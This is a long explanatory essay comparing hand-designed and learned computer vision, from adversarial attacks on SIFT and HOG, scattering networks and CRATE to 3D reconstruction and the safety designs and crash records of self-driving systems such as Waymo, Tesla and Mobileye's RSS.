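In 2009, Hsu and colleagues proposed an attack on SIFT that alters the photograph around each keypoint so that the point is no longer higher or lower than all its neighbours. In principle, this would let someone hide a pirated picture from a copy-detection system. Do, Kijak and colleagues tested the attack in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010), using a search system with 100,000 photographs. They attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths, and the system still found the original every time.

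At its highest strength, the attack removed 871 of an average photograph's 1,034 keypoints but created 605 new ones. Most of these were so close to the old ones that their descriptors still matched. The attackers had not foreseen this, even though SIFT's rule for choosing keypoints is completely explicit.

The same knowledge of the rule soon helped attackers succeed. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* describes attacks that remove keypoints and forge others in a controlled way. These attacks did hide photographs from a search system of the same size. An open design makes a system easier for both defenders and attackers to study.

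For HOG, the most direct evidence comes from Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. There was some reason to hope that HOG would resist, since it discards fine detail when it sorts gradients into bins. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They created adversarial images against VGG16, a 16-layer network, then gave the same images to classifiers that used HOG and to a version of AlexNet. Some of their results are:

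| System | Training images, unaltered | Same images, one-step attack | Same images, several-step attack | New images, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG with linear SVM | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| HOG with non-linear SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |
| AlexNet | 90% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| VGG16 (target of the attack) | 98% | 18% | 1% | 89% |

Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG gives no inherent protection, and report that its classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy at this attack strength. The larger figures are probably misleading because the researchers attacked images on which the classifiers had trained, and the non-linear SVM had evidently memorised many of them. Its accuracy on the attacked images was 31.0%, close to the 33.4% it reached on new, unaltered ones, so the attack may have done little more than remove the advantage of having memorised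 the images.

The linear SVM is a better test because it had memorised almost nothing. It still lost about a third of its accuracy, and at twice the attack strength its accuracy was 17.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. AlexNet, which was also tested on images made for another system, lost only 14%.

VGG16 did far worse than any of them, but it was the only system whose own weights the attackers used, so comparing it with HOG would exaggerate HOG's safety. Mohammed and colleagues, whom Hsain and colleagues cite, attacked HOG-based classifiers directly in a medical application and found them substantially vulnerable. The researchers ran the 2026 experiment only once, with one small dataset and one target network, so the exact numbers are provisional.

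Designed features may still be useful as part of a defence. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) combines SIFT with neural networks and reports better resistance to small, invisible changes. The method does less well when an attack visibly alters shapes and textures, and reducing the photograph to keypoints also loses information the classifier could have used. So as of early 2026, there was little evidence that switching back to designed features would solve the problem.

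### What construction could guarantee

Engineered features did provide some guarantees that don't depend on testing. Adding 20 to every pixel of any photograph leaves the gradients, and therefore HOG's output, unchanged as long as no pixel reaches the maximum value. A classifier that receives only HOG features must then give the same score, whatever its weights are. This guarantee covers the whole system and follows from one line of algebra about the first stage. Training AlexNet on photographs with altered colours made it less sensitive to lighting but didn't guarantee that its scores would stay the same. Subtracting each photograph's average brightness before the first layer would have provided that guarantee, though.

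Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, offered a more ambitious guarantee. Their system is a convolutional network whose filters come from a formula instead of training. The filters are wavelets, short ripples that respond to detail of a particular size and direction. The program applies them, keeps the strength of each response, applies more wavelets to the result and averages over small regions. No step can increase the distance between two images, so for any photograph x and altered version x′,

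‖S(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

where S(x) is the list of features and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. A small change in the pixels can therefore cause only a small change in the features. Another theorem covers slight stretching and bending, which changes the features roughly in proportion to how strong the distortion is. Oyallon and Mallat say this guarantees that the features avoid the instability seen in AlexNet.

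The theorem covers only the features, not the classifier fitted to them. With a linear classifier whose weights have length ‖w‖, the score can change by at most ‖w‖ times the length of the change to the image. Suppose ‖w‖ is 0.5 and a photograph of a car scores 1.5. No change of length less than 3 can push the score below zero. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the photograph's 196,608 values by 4/255 makes a change of length √196,608 × 4/255, or about 7. The guarantee is valid but doesn't rule out such an attack. To get a useful guarantee, the designers would also have to limit the classifier's weights while keeping its scores high.

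The best safety argument for constructed vision systems is therefore that designers can prove narrow properties for every input. Being able to replace individual stages is a further practical benefit. There is much less evidence that readable parts make a system predictable or hard to fool. Designers could prove properties they could define in terms of pixels, such as "adding 20 to every value changes nothing", but nobody had such a definition for "never misses a pedestrian". Dalal and Triggs had to train their detector on labelled photographs, and finding out how often it missed a pedestrian required testing, just as it would with a neural network.

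## How good can a designed vision system be, and where do designed parts survive?

Oyallon and Mallat's wavelet network extended an earlier design by Bruna and Mallat, which rests on Mallat's proof that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the features. That guarantee would be more useful if such a network also classified photographs well. Several groups have since tested how well such systems can do on ImageNet, usually by starting with untrained features and learning one more stage at a time from data. Their experiments show more directly than the contests did which parts of a vision system people can design without losing much accuracy.

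### The scattering transform

Researchers call this kind of wavelet network a scattering transform. Its features have to stay nearly the same when an object moves by a few pixels, and the simplest way to do that is to average over a small region. Averaging brightness would wipe out the detail, so the program measures the detail first. For example, a row of pixels that crosses fine stripes might have brightness values of 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0. A very simple wavelet subtracts each pixel from the next, so its responses alternate between 10 and −10 and average to zero, as they would for a blank wall. If the program drops the signs before averaging (an operation called the modulus), the average is 10 for the stripes and 0 for the wall. The stripes still average 10 when they shift by one pixel.

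Averaging still loses information about how the detail is arranged. For example, an even texture with response strengths of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 has the same average as a patchy one with strengths of 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20, 0, 0. The program also applies a second, broader wavelet to the strengths before averaging. If that wavelet compares each pair of values with the next pair, it gives 0 for the even texture and 20 for the patchy one after the signs are removed.

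Real scattering transforms use two-dimensional ripples of several sizes and angles. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) used three sizes and eight angles, which gives 24 measurements in the first round. The second round uses only ripples coarser than those in the first, because the other combinations carry almost no signal. That leaves three pairs of sizes and 64 pairs of angles, or 192 measurements. Adding the plain average gives 217 numbers per colour, or 651 per position for three colours. The first round resembles SIFT, which adds up edge strengths by direction in small cells. The second round recovers some of the detail that SIFT's totals lose.

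Such features should ignore only so much variation. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) illustrates this with a chain of small deformations that together change what an image shows, so features that ignored every deformation would confuse different objects.

### Adding one learned stage

A linear classifier on scattering features picks the right ImageNet category on its first guess only 26.1% of the time, as Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*. HOG may have discarded too much information, but scattering keeps nearly all of it in a form the classifier can't use. The transform describes a 224-by-224 crop with about 300,000 numbers, twice as many as the crop contains, and a program can recover the image from them, so lost information is not the main reason for the low accuracy. The transform handles shifts and small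 distortions, but photographs in a category also differ in background clutter and in the patterns on the objects.

The group added a learned dictionary of 2,048 patterns. At each position, the program approximates the scattering description β as a sum of a few patterns, with weights α that are zero or positive. It looks for the weights that minimise

½‖β − Dα‖² + λ × (the sum of the weights)

where D is the dictionary and λ sets the price of using a pattern. Suppose β is (0.9, 0.1), the two patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.2. The best weights are 0.7 and 0, so the strong component shrinks a little and the weak one disappears. After training, only about 4% of the weights were not zero.

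The program finds the weights in twelve repeated steps. Each step consists of weighted sums followed by replacing negative values with zero, so it has the same form as a layer of a neural network, and backpropagation can adjust the dictionary to reduce classification errors. With this one dictionary, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 51.6%. A larger classifier, with two hidden layers like AlexNet's, raised it to 59.2%, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet itself. (A learned step that shortened the description beforehand contributed less than two points.)

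Systems built on SIFT could also still be improved. In 2015, Perronnin and Larlus put a learned multi-layer classifier on top of SIFT and Fisher vectors and reached 55.6%, almost matching AlexNet, which was by then three years old and far from the best network.

Zarka and colleagues wanted a network they could analyse mathematically, and one of their experiments showed how much accuracy they gave up for this. Each of the twelve steps uses the dictionary twice, once to compare the current approximation with the description and once to correct the weights. When they let training choose a separate matrix for the correction, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.8%, but the steps no longer solved the minimisation problem, and they no longer had a mathematical account of what the network was computing.

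Even for the more constrained version, the theorem guarantees fast convergence only when the number of active patterns times their largest overlap is below 0.5. In the trained network the product is about 60, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The steps still converged well when the group ran them.

### Keeping the filters and learning how to combine them

Oyallon and colleagues used scattering as the first stage of a residual network, or ResNet, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. With ten learned layers on top of the scattering transform, the hybrid had a top-5 error of 11.4%, compared with 11.1% for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. The hybrid had 12.8 million weights and the ordinary network 11.7 million, so the designed stage reduced the number of layers but not the number of weights. Training a larger network, a 200-layer ResNet, lowered the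 error to 5.8%.

The designed stage also made the learned stage after it easier to study. In a simpler version of the system, the inputs to the first learned layer had known sizes and angles, so the researchers could see that the layer was learning to ignore local rotations. They rewrote the layer's weights in terms of angular frequencies and set 80% of the resulting values to zero, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

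In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), Zarka, Guth and Mallat kept the wavelets throughout the network. Each wavelet produces a map of its responses, called a channel. Training could choose only how to combine the channels at each position, so no learned filter compared neighbouring positions. With a fixed rule for combining channels, the top-1 error was 73.0%. Learning the combinations reduced it to 42.3%. Adding another learned step at each scale, which suppresses weak responses much as the dictionary did, reduced it to 29.7%, compared with 30.2% for an 18-layer ResNet.

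Here are the main results as accuracies:

| Designed | Learned | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scattering transform | linear classifier | 26.1% |
| Whole scattering transform | larger classifier | 42.0% |
| Whole scattering transform | dictionary and linear classifier | 51.6% |
| Whole scattering transform | dictionary and larger classifier | 59.2% |
| Wavelets at every scale | channel combinations and linear classifier | 57.7% |
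| Wavelets at every scale | the same, plus suppression of weak responses | 70.3% |
| Scattering as first stage only | ten-layer ResNet | 68.7% |
| Layout of the network only | all filters of an 18-layer ResNet | 69.8% |

Accuracy depends more on which stages are learned than on how many. Using fixed values for the small filters that compare neighbouring pixels barely reduces accuracy, probably because shifts, sizes and angles work the same way in photographs of dogs and of teapots. Fixing how the filter responses combine reduces it a lot, because the useful combinations depend on the categories. Where the learning happens also matters. The 2020 network made just over half as many errors as earlier systems that had added several learned layers and a large classifier after the last wavelet.

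Fixed filters made the 2020 network larger than the ResNet, with 31.2 million weights compared with 11.7 million. Wavelets not tuned to the task produce many channels, so the matrices that combine them have to be large. A more recent compromise, in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), is to start with a network that computes the scattering transform exactly, then let training change the filters too.

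Fixed filters don't seem to make the later features easier for people to recognise. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built an 11-layer network with fixed wavelets and fitted the channel combinations to 10,000 photographs without labels. Participants saw photographs that strongly activated one of the network's last-layer channels and had to pick a matching group from two options. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for the same network before fitting and 96% for a conventional network trained on all of ImageNet. The conventional network had far more data, so the test doesn't compare the two designs fairly, but it doesn't support the idea that features have to be designed to be recognisable.

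### CRATE and layers derived from an objective

Most image networks since about 2020 have been transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a photograph into patches, for example a 14 × 14 grid of patches that are each 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The network then alternates between attention blocks and MLP blocks. An attention block updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others, giving more weight to tokens that match it well. An MLP block passes each token separately through a small two-layer network. Engineers arrived at this arrangement largely by trial and error.

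CRATE (coding rate transformer) is an attempt to derive a similar arrangement from a stated goal, which uses the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the tokens at a given precision. In simplified form, the rate is ½ Σ log₂(1 + sᵢ), where sᵢ measures how spread out the tokens are in direction i. Tokens that lie along few directions take fewer bits to store. If the tokens have a spread of 3 in each of two directions, the rate is ½ × (2 + 2) = 2 bits. If they have a spread of 6 in one direction and 0 in the other, it is ½ × log₂ 7, or about 1.4 bits.

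Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, describe the full goal, which is to make

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₁

as large as possible. Z holds all the tokens, and R is their overall coding rate. Rᶜ adds up the rates measured within several groups of directions, and ‖Z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the numbers. A good set of tokens is therefore spread out overall, compact within each group of directions, and mostly zero.

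Each CRATE layer takes two steps towards this goal. The first is approximately a gradient step that reduces Rᶜ by changing the tokens as a photograph passes through the network. The formula the designers derived for this step closely resembles attention, but it needs one matrix where ordinary attention needs three. The second step makes the tokens sparser using a dictionary, much as in the scattering network. Although people derived the form of the computation, ordinary training with backpropagation still has to learn nearly all the numbers in it from data, including the directions and the dictionaries.

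The base-sized version of the original CRATE reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.0% for a ViT with the same patch size but more training data. Making CRATE larger added only half a point. Yang and colleagues then changed the sparsifying step to create CRATE-α. In a version with large patches, a dictionary with four times as many patterns raised accuracy by 5.3 points, a separate dictionary for turning the sparse code back into tokens raised it by another 2.0, and adding the result to the block's input raised it by a further 0.7. CRATE-α reached 85.1% with smaller patches, a larger model and a larger training set.

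The group holds that these changes preserve the mathematical interpretation. That is debatable for the separate dictionary, since the objective doesn't require one. The dictionary resembles the separate matrix in the scattering network, which raised accuracy but invalidated the derivation. The modified block also looks a lot like the MLP that CRATE was designed to replace. It multiplies the tokens by one matrix, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the input. If it took one sparsifying step instead of two, it would be an ordinary MLP block with a fixed threshold.

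There is also some doubt about what the derivation explains. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) tested a related design and found that the quantity its attention blocks should reduce did mostly fall from layer to layer. But each layer learns its own directions, so the layers don't all work on the same problem. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (Zhou and Yang, 2026), which refines that design, explicitly does not claim that the layers together minimize a single shared objective.

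### Against the best learned models

On images, networks with a derived layout now score about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points lower than ViTs. The fairest comparison for CRATE-α is with a ViT of similar size that uses nearly the same amount of computation per photograph. CRATE-α scored 84.6% and that ViT scored 85.2%. The *Token Statistics Transformer* scored 80.3%, against 81.8% for a ViT with about a quarter more weights.

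The gap was wider for text. A CRATE-α about the same size as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had a loss of 3.14, compared with GPT-2's 2.85. On average, it gave the correct next piece of text a probability about a quarter lower than GPT-2 did. Yang and colleagues stopped its training at 55% of the planned length, so finishing the training might have closed some of the gap.

In return, CRATE's attention seems to separate objects from their backgrounds somewhat better, without being trained to. When a program used each model's features to outline objects, the base-sized CRATE-α scored 1.1 out of 100 and a comparable ViT scored 0.4. Both scores are very poor, so the difference is only weak evidence that CRATE-α is easier to understand.

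The best learned systems now score higher than CRATE-α. Meta's Xray-Visual, which Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Xray-Visual Models*, reached 89.3% on ImageNet with two billion weights and more than 15 billion image-caption pairs. The largest CRATE-α, which scored 85.1%, had about 250 million weights, so the four-point difference mostly reflects scale. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports that a smaller learned model, Meta's base-sized DINOv3, scored 83.6% with only a linear classifier fitted to its features. That is slightly more than the best base-sized CRATE-α, which had all its weights tuned for ImageNet.

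Nobody seems to have trained a derived network at the scale of Xray-Visual, and most of the work in 2026 has had other aims. Zhou and Yang tested their refinement on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy from 86.42% to 86.81%, or 39 more correct answers out of 10,000, in a single training run. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, removed CRATE's dictionary step. Their network scored 88.88% on the same dataset, compared with 89.18% for CRATE, with about 31% fewer weights. Smaller networks are useful, but these results don't narrow the accuracy gap with the leading systems.

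Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), who include some of CRATE's developers, argue more broadly in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers can all be interpreted as step-by-step optimisation of how compactly they represent data. If they are right, theory can explain why these networks work, though engineers found them by experiment, and may suggest simpler ones. Theory would not restore what people liked about hand-written rules. An engineer can learn from a derivation what a layer is for, but still can't look up in the weights why the network confused a Samoyed with a wolf.

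### Designed parts in everyday use

Outside the benchmarks, designed vision has lasted best where people can write down exactly what they want to measure. One such task is 3D reconstruction, which turns ordinary photographs of an object, such as a church, into a model of its shape. The traditional program finds SIFT keypoints, matches them between photographs and works out where the cameras must have been for the matches to fit together. It then calculates depth with a geometric formula that more training data can't improve. Suppose two parallel cameras stand 0.5 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the corner of a window appears 50 pixels further left in one picture than in the other. The corner is 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 10 metres away.

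The last stage, bundle adjustment, adjusts all the estimated cameras and points together until each point would appear as close as possible to where the photographs show it. Unlike Oxford's ImageNet entry, this pipeline uses a single final error to correct its early estimates. It adjusts positions and angles, which people can read and check with a tape measure.

Matching depends much more on appearance, and learned methods have partly replaced designed ones there. Networks such as SuperPoint and LightGlue find and match keypoints, and help most when the light or viewpoint has changed a lot between photographs. Their matches can go into the same geometric stages as SIFT's. COLMAP, a widely used open-source reconstruction program, was originally built around SIFT, which remains a reasonable choice for sharp, overlapping photographs of a textured object.

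VGGT, a transformer that researchers at Oxford and Meta presented in 2025, replaces far more of the pipeline. It takes one to hundreds of photographs and directly predicts the camera parameters, depths and 3D points within seconds. Running bundle adjustment on its output still made the camera parameters more accurate, so the geometry looks harder to replace than SIFT. VGGT also compares patches across all the photographs, so the computation it needs rises steeply with their number. This favours the older programs for very large collections, at least until someone finds a more efficient version.

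Factories allow another kind of exactness because engineers control the camera, the lighting and the position of the object. To measure a drilled hole, a program can find the edge where brightness changes fastest and count the pixels across. If each pixel covers 0.02 millimetres and the hole should measure 10 millimetres, give or take 0.05, the program accepts widths from 497.5 to 502.5 pixels, with edge positions estimated to a fraction of a pixel. An inspector can read that rule and change it when the tolerance changes. Scratches and stains are harder to define, so a learned detector has the same advantage with them as it does with cats.

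QR codes go a step further, because people designed the object as well as the program. Each of the three large corner squares is designed so that any line across it through the centre crosses dark, light, dark, light and dark stretches in the proportions 1:1:3:1:1. A phone can search for those proportions with a few lines of code. Nobody could write such a rule for a wheel, because carmakers don't design wheels to be easy for software to find.

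Low power use gives hand-designed vision methods only limited protection from replacement by neural networks. Dalal and Triggs's HOG pedestrian detector scores 3,285 windows in a 640-by-480 image at one scale, if the window moves 8 pixels at a time. With 3,780 weights per window, the scoring takes about 12 million multiplications. A base-sized ViT needs about 17.6 billion operations for one much smaller image. But engineers have designed convolutional networks for phones that need a few hundred million operations or fewer, so when power is tight they often choose a smaller network over HOG. Fixed methods are still used for the simplest jobs, such as measuring an optical mouse's movement by comparing successive pictures of the desk.

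Human design also survives in the largest learned systems, in the choice of training data. Xray-Visual used WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary of concepts, to find out which things its captions mentioned too often or too rarely. Rebalancing the training data accordingly raised the accuracy of a smaller test model from 65.4% to 72.7%, a bigger gain than any of the changes to CRATE's layers produced.

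Finally, designed features can help make up for missing training data. With 500 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, Oyallon and colleagues' hybrid reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary network. With 1,000, the hybrid's lead shrank from 8 points to 2, and networks trained on the full set of 50,000 beat it by up to 3 points. Passi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used networks to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. Starting from features fitted without labels helped with 1,000 training images but made little difference with 10,000.

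In both studies, though, the ordinary networks were trained from scratch. Someone with 500 labelled photographs today would more likely take a network already trained on millions of others and fit a small classifier to its features. Used this way, DINOv3 distinguishes 102 kinds of flower with 99.7% accuracy. The advantage of designed features should therefore last longest for images unlike those on the internet. *Beyond classification* (2026) covers one such case, the search for merging galaxies in images 36 pixels wide, taken in green, red and infrared light. Galaxies can appear at any orientation, and one of the systems tested uses fixed wavelets at eight angles as its first stage and learns the later stages.

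## Has the need for safety kept engineered pipelines in self-driving cars?

If the need for safety has kept hand-built recognition in use anywhere, it should be in self-driving cars. A system that is readable or comes with a guarantee might have an advantage in driving that it lacked on the vision benchmarks, because a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian can kill someone, and regulators can take it off the road. Designed systems also had a long head start. When Alex Kendall started the London company Wayve in 2017, most self-driving software consisted of huge hand-coded programs meant to cover every unusual case, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

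### From sensors to steering

The traditional design is a pipeline of four stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. Perception detects a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second and a stationary van. Prediction estimates that the cyclist will swing out in two seconds, planning sets a slower speed to keep the car behind the cyclist, and control calculates how hard to brake. Engineers can test or replace each stage separately. Many of these systems also use high-definition (HD) maps, which record lanes and other road features in advance, so perception has less to detect.

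Driving pipelines have the same credit assignment problem as the old object detectors. Engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with planning, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. PASCAL VOC, for example, would accept a box shifted sideways by 30% of the object's width. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is 54 centimetres, which can decide whether there is room to pass.

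In the end-to-end alternative, a network learns to turn sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. If a human driver braked for a cyclist and the network would have kept going, training on that error also adjusts the layers that detect cyclists.

The two designs overlap, because "end to end" describes how engineers train a system more than how they lay it out. A network can have separate modules and still learn end to end, as Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

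### What the four companies run

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's system as mostly learned, despite the company's reputation for hand-written rules. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A third takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. During training, errors are passed back through all three networks to adjust them. In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's networks now learn what to record.

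Waymo's engineers still specify a good deal. They require the networks to output objects and road features in a readable form, alongside the learned numbers that pass between modules, and they supply HD maps. They have also added a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, so the layer is not simply a list of hand-written rules. Waymo doesn't say how much of it people wrote.

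Tesla comes closest to pure end-to-end driving. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, its head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), describes one network that takes in camera video, navigation data, sound and the car's own motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. By Elluswamy's rough estimate, it has to reduce two billion pieces of input to two pieces of output. Tesla's earlier modular system was easier to debug, but its engineers found human judgements too hard to write down. For example, if there were a large puddle in the car's lane, a rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, while most drivers would see that the road ahead was empty and go round.

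Tesla's network also produces readable outputs, including vehicles, traffic lights, road edges and explanations in words. Engineers use them to trace a bad decision to, say, a misjudged distance. Each car has two computers that run copies of the network and check each other. That protects against a broken chip, but copies of one network tend to make the same perception mistakes. Elluswamy doesn't describe any separate layer of explicit rules.

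Wayve also relies on learning from driving experience, with much less use of HD maps and hand-coded rules. IoT Insider reports that it began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, with a trained driver on board to supervise. Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. The company's next platform will run on an operating system certified for safety, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. That kind of certification covers whether the computer runs its programs reliably, so it can't show that a network will notice a cyclist.

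Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, defends engineered structure most openly. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate modules for sensing, planning and acting, each with its own learned models, plus a set of safety principles that "don't need to be learned". *Autonomous decisions* admits that dividing the task this way builds in some error, but argues that a pure end-to-end system would need enormous amounts of data to make up for its lack of structure. Mobileye also retains some designed perception, detecting vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between cameras, as in 3D reconstruction. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the company is adding a slower layer that reasons about social situations and keeping it separate from fast safety decisions.

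The companies are describing their own products and have reasons to exaggerate. Tesla and Wayve appeal to investors by sounding like the leading AI laboratories, while Waymo and Mobileye benefit from sounding careful. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that the real differences are probably smaller than either side admits.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's safety principles are the best-documented designed layer in the industry. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test driving could never establish safety. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assumed society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Verifying a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30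 miles per hour. Any change to the planning software could mean repeating all of that driving.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The simplest is not to hit someone from behind. To find a safe following distance, RSS assumes a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum distance is

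d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car promises to brake at b_min or harder, and assumes that the front car will never brake harder than b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). RSS leaves the other values to regulators, so this example assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. While responding, the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs 31² ÷ 8, or about 120 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30² ÷ 16, or about 56 metres. The safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

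While the gap is larger than 79 metres, the car may drive freely within its normal limits. Once the gap falls below that, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance shrinks as the cars slow down. If the car has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay still. When several cars are nearby, the program calculates the acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

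The proof that this works is short. A collision can't happen while the distance is safe, so the distance must become unsafe first. The formula ensures that a car that starts responding at that moment will stop in time, even in the assumed worst case. The car ends up either stationary or back at a safe distance, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

RSS is therefore a small working example of what Dalrymple and colleagues want. The equations of motion are the world model, "never run into the car in front" is the specification, and the proof serves as the verifier. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, treats RSS as a set of limits on the driving program. The program can be a neural network, because the proof depends only on the car obeying those limits.

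RSS is designed to guarantee that the car will not cause an accident. It can't stop someone else from crashing into the car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that avoiding every situation where that could happen would mean "staying in the parking lot". The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or the rear car can't brake at least as hard as b_min.

More cautious assumptions make the car less useful. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would be 135 metres. If ice limited the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car still had grip, it would be about 440 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that people would not want a car that always kept the distance needed for an icy hill, and proposes separate limits for narrowly defined conditions. The car then has to identify which conditions it is in. The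 required response can also be harsh on passengers, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out.

The formula takes the distance and both speeds as given, so its largest assumption is that the perception system measures them correctly. If the car in front is 60 metres away but the system reports 90, the rule lets the self-driving car accelerate. If the system misses the car in front altogether, the rule has no distance to check.

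Mobileye has a proof for its planner, but it relies on statistics and backup sensors for perception. One perception subsystem uses only cameras, and another uses lidar and radar. If each missed something critical in one hour out of 32,000, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, the scale that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose. But the calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If heavy snow defeated both subsystems in one hour out of a million, they would fail together about a thousand times as often as calculated.

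### The safety record

The best public data come from Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities. It leaves motorways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The rates per million miles are:

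| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. The second row depends partly on an adjustment, because Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the difference would still be about 74%.

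An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. After the researchers removed duplicates and crashes too minor for a person to report, 64 Waymo crashes remained. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

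This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. It can't show that they meet the target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, since 271 million miles is less than 1% of 30 billion. Injury counts may also make robotaxis look safer than they are, because they often have nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that by late 2026 Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

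Tesla's evidence is much weaker. Elluswamy says that more than 10 billion miles of data show that driving with its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually. But a person has to supervise FSD in customers' cars, so the figure measures the system and an attentive driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on. As of June 2026, Tesla runs robotaxis without a driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas, but IIHS found that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis.

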